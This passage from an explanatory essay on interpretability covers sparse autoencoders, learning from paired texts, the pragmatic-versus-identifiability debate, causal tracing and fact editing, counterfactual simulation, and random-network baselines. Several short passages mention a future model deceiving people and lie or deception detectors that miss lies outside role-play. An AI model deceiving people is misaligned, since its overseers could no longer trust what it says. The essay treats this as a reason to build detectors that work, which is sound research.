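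The sparsity penalty adds up the sizes of the active features. For a review that praises both, A needs two features of size 1. B needs only one, of size 1.41, because the point (1, 1) is 1.41 units from zero. Here are the penalties for the 100 reviews from the first section:

| Review praises | Reviews | Penalty per review, A | Penalty per review, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Only one | 5 | 1 | 1 |
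| Neither | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for all 100** | | **101** | **73** |

Training would therefore favour B, even though B has no feature for service, which is the only thing the classifier relies on. The correlation between food and service is only part of the reason, because B would still have a lower penalty (85 compared with 100) if all four kinds of review were equally common.

Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem that an autoencoder's features can be mixed in any reversible way without making the reconstruction worse, as long as the decoder undoes the mixing. A sparsity penalty rules out many of these mixtures, but it favours compact features, which need not match the concepts people have in mind.

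### Learning from pairs

*Causal representation learning* studies the conditions under which a method must recover the right variables. It usually assumes that some concepts c produce the data x through an unknown function, x = g(c). Recovering the right variables then means recovering c, except perhaps for the order and scale of its entries. This is provably impossible without further assumptions or information. The extra information often comes from data in which something has changed the concepts.

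Joshi and colleagues proposed the sparse shift autoencoder in 2025. It learns from the shift between paired texts that differ in a few concepts, again with a preference for few active features. Nobody has to label which concepts differ.

A simplified version shows why pairs help. Suppose the autoencoder has exactly two features. Of 100 pairs of reviews, 40 change only the service, 40 change only the food, and 20 change both in the same direction. With one feature for service and one for food, the total penalty is 40 + 40 + 20 × 2 = 120. If the features instead lie along the two diagonals, every shift adds 1.41, for a total of 141, so the penalty is now lower when the features match the separate concepts.

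If all 100 pairs changed both, the totals would be 200 and 141, and the autoencoder would learn a feature for overall quality instead. Joshi and colleagues give the same warning about sentiment and topic. The limit on the number of features also matters. A third feature for "both changed" would reduce the total from 120 to 108, so pairs alone wouldn't be enough in this version. The proof for the real method also depends on conditions, including enough variety in which concepts change.

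Even a successful recovery, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the concept.

Another option is to fix the meaning of the concepts with labels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, whose developers annotated its training text with more than 33,000 concepts and built a layer for them into the model. The paper reports that concept representations match human-readable labels more closely as such models grow. Part of Steerling-8B's prediction still goes through unlabeled representations, whose meaning is not fixed.

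### Judging methods by their results

Proofs of identifiability rely on assumptions about how concepts produce text, which nobody can fully check in a large model. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed another standard in a blog post, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, then judge a method by its results on those tasks rather than by internal scores such as reconstruction error.

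There is a strong case for testing explanations on tasks with checkable answers. Using such a task, researchers found that natural language autoencoders' texts didn't help other models predict the effects of edits to prompts, even though the autoencoders reconstructed activations fairly well. Such tasks also make it easy to include a simple alternative for comparison, which in that case was reading the conversation.

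A method can also be useful without finding the one correct set of concepts. A detector for blocking dangerous requests only has to work, even if several directions in the activations would do equally well. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge several practical successes achieved without proof of identifiability. For instance, researchers have taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from a chess program and have steered models to refuse requests.

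They reply that success on a chosen task is evidence about the ultimate goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail the goal. For example, a lie detector that only recognises role-play would do well on test conversations in which nearly all the lies, and hardly any of the honest statements, occur in role-play, but it would miss a lie told in an ordinary conversation. Joshi and colleagues cite a real failure of this general kind, in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features did badly on new kinds of data.

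The reply is correct, but the solution is a better task, in which the tester includes lies outside role-play and honest statements within it. A pragmatist has good reason to agree. Causal theory helps by showing which factors have to vary separately, but it hasn't yet replaced testing. Joshi and colleagues say that identifiability makes such failures predictable, but they leave it to future work to show that their framework can predict them in advance.

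The two sides also disagree less than it seems. Joshi and colleagues accept that the purpose determines how precisely a method must recover the concepts. A yes-or-no classifier needs much less precision than a method for editing individual pieces of knowledge.

Their requirements matter most when nobody can run the relevant task. A developer may have no examples of a future model deceiving people, and must then rely on an argument that a deception detector will work on that model. The developer should state the argument's assumptions, though even a mathematical guarantee is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

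### Locating a fact did not help to edit it

A causal finding should be most useful for changing a model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, could correctly recall.

The researchers located each fact with *causal tracing*. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If the probability rises to 0.5, the tracing effect is (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%.

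To edit a fact, they mainly used ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's developers had selected layer 6 for GPT-J based on average causal tracing results. An edit's score is the rise in the probability of the false answer, divided by the largest possible rise.

In layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was slightly negative (−0.13). It should have been positive if editing works best where the model stores the fact. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

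ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. These high scores left little variation for the tracing effect to explain, and the last layer may account for much of the 94.7%. But if an edit works at almost any layer, an editor doesn't need to know where the fact is. Hase and colleagues also report similar results with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets.

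They then tried editing tasks that resemble causal tracing more closely. In one, called Fact Forcing, the editor has to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise that causal tracing adds to the input. Tracing effects were related to editing success in this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing layers by their tracing effects.

Causal tracing measures which activations can restore a model's answer, but someone editing the model wants to know which weights they can change to override it. In the terms Joshi and colleagues propose, these are two different estimands (quantities to be estimated), and evidence about one may not be enough to determine the other. An edit may work through a path the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues suggested for factual recall. The experiment therefore supports the call for precise claims,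 but it also gives pragmatists a reason to test usefulness separately.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Causal findings have done better at predicting when a model will be wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies distributed alignment search to find an internal variable that Llama 3 8B uses when it solves a task correctly. If the model doesn't compute this variable properly on a new input, the researchers expect its answer to be wrong.

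In the sentences where John gives something to Mary, the variable is whether the right name comes first or second. Suppose the model answers an unfamiliar sentence with the first name. The researchers copy the variable's value from that run into runs on, say, ten familiar sentences that the model gets right. If the model then names the first person in nine of the ten, its answer to the unfamiliar sentence scores 0.9. If it does so in only four, the answer is suspect. Huang and colleagues call this method *counterfactual simulation*.

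They compared it with two common methods. One uses the probability the model gives to its own answer, and the other trains a probe on activations at the last token of the prompt to detect mistakes. The test inputs differed from the familiar ones in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. The table gives the AUROC (guessing scores 0.5) for some of these changes. For the model's own probability, it gives the best of several versions.

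| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Model's own probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison, lira sign instead of dollar sign | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Factual questions, different examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

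Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of 10 such changes. On familiar price comparisons, the probe had scored higher, at 0.955 against 0.907. Observational tests on familiar inputs would therefore have ranked the probe higher, even though it failed when the currency sign changed.

Examining the right variable explains only part of the advantage. When Huang and colleagues trained a probe on the causal variable itself, it also scored 0.955 on familiar price comparisons and fell to 0.693 with the lira sign. Copying the variable into other runs and observing the result was more reliable than the probe.

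However, the method needs a proposed algorithm for the task and a variable from it that has been located in the model, and each prediction takes many extra runs. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the model's own probability was a better predictor (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the questions cover many subjects and share only their format, so the proposed algorithm leaves out most of what the model does to answer them.

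A high interchange intervention accuracy isn't enough either. Some variables in earlier layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. When two candidate variables have similar accuracies, Huang and colleagues propose also comparing how well they predict mistakes. Their results are a good argument for causal methods by the pragmatists' own standard, though two of the researchers had helped develop distributed alignment search.

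### Random networks and statistical tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The scanner measures so many places that some will match by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with a BERT model with random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

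Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove some of the correlations, but the probe might still succeed, because even a random network's activations contain information about the words. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned this information.

Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend a test against random networks. The researcher applies the same method to many copies of the network with random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network, and 3 of 99 random copies do at least as well. Including the trained network, 4 of 100 networks reach that score, so the p-value is 0.04. If the random copies average 72%, the probe's advantage is 8 percentage points, rather than the 30 by which it beats guessing. When Méloux and colleagues applied their own version of this test to probes,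 some findings disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

They consider this a very low bar. A probe for food could easily pass the test on the restaurant classifier, which ignores the food.

They argue that the deeper problem is identifiability, because several incompatible explanations may fit all the evidence. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty, and judging it by how well it predicts the results of interventions. They concede that interpretability researchers haven't yet stated their questions precisely enough to apply the formal theory. But a researcher can already test an explanation against random weights and against a serious rival, as in the comparison of "it reads food" with "it reads service".
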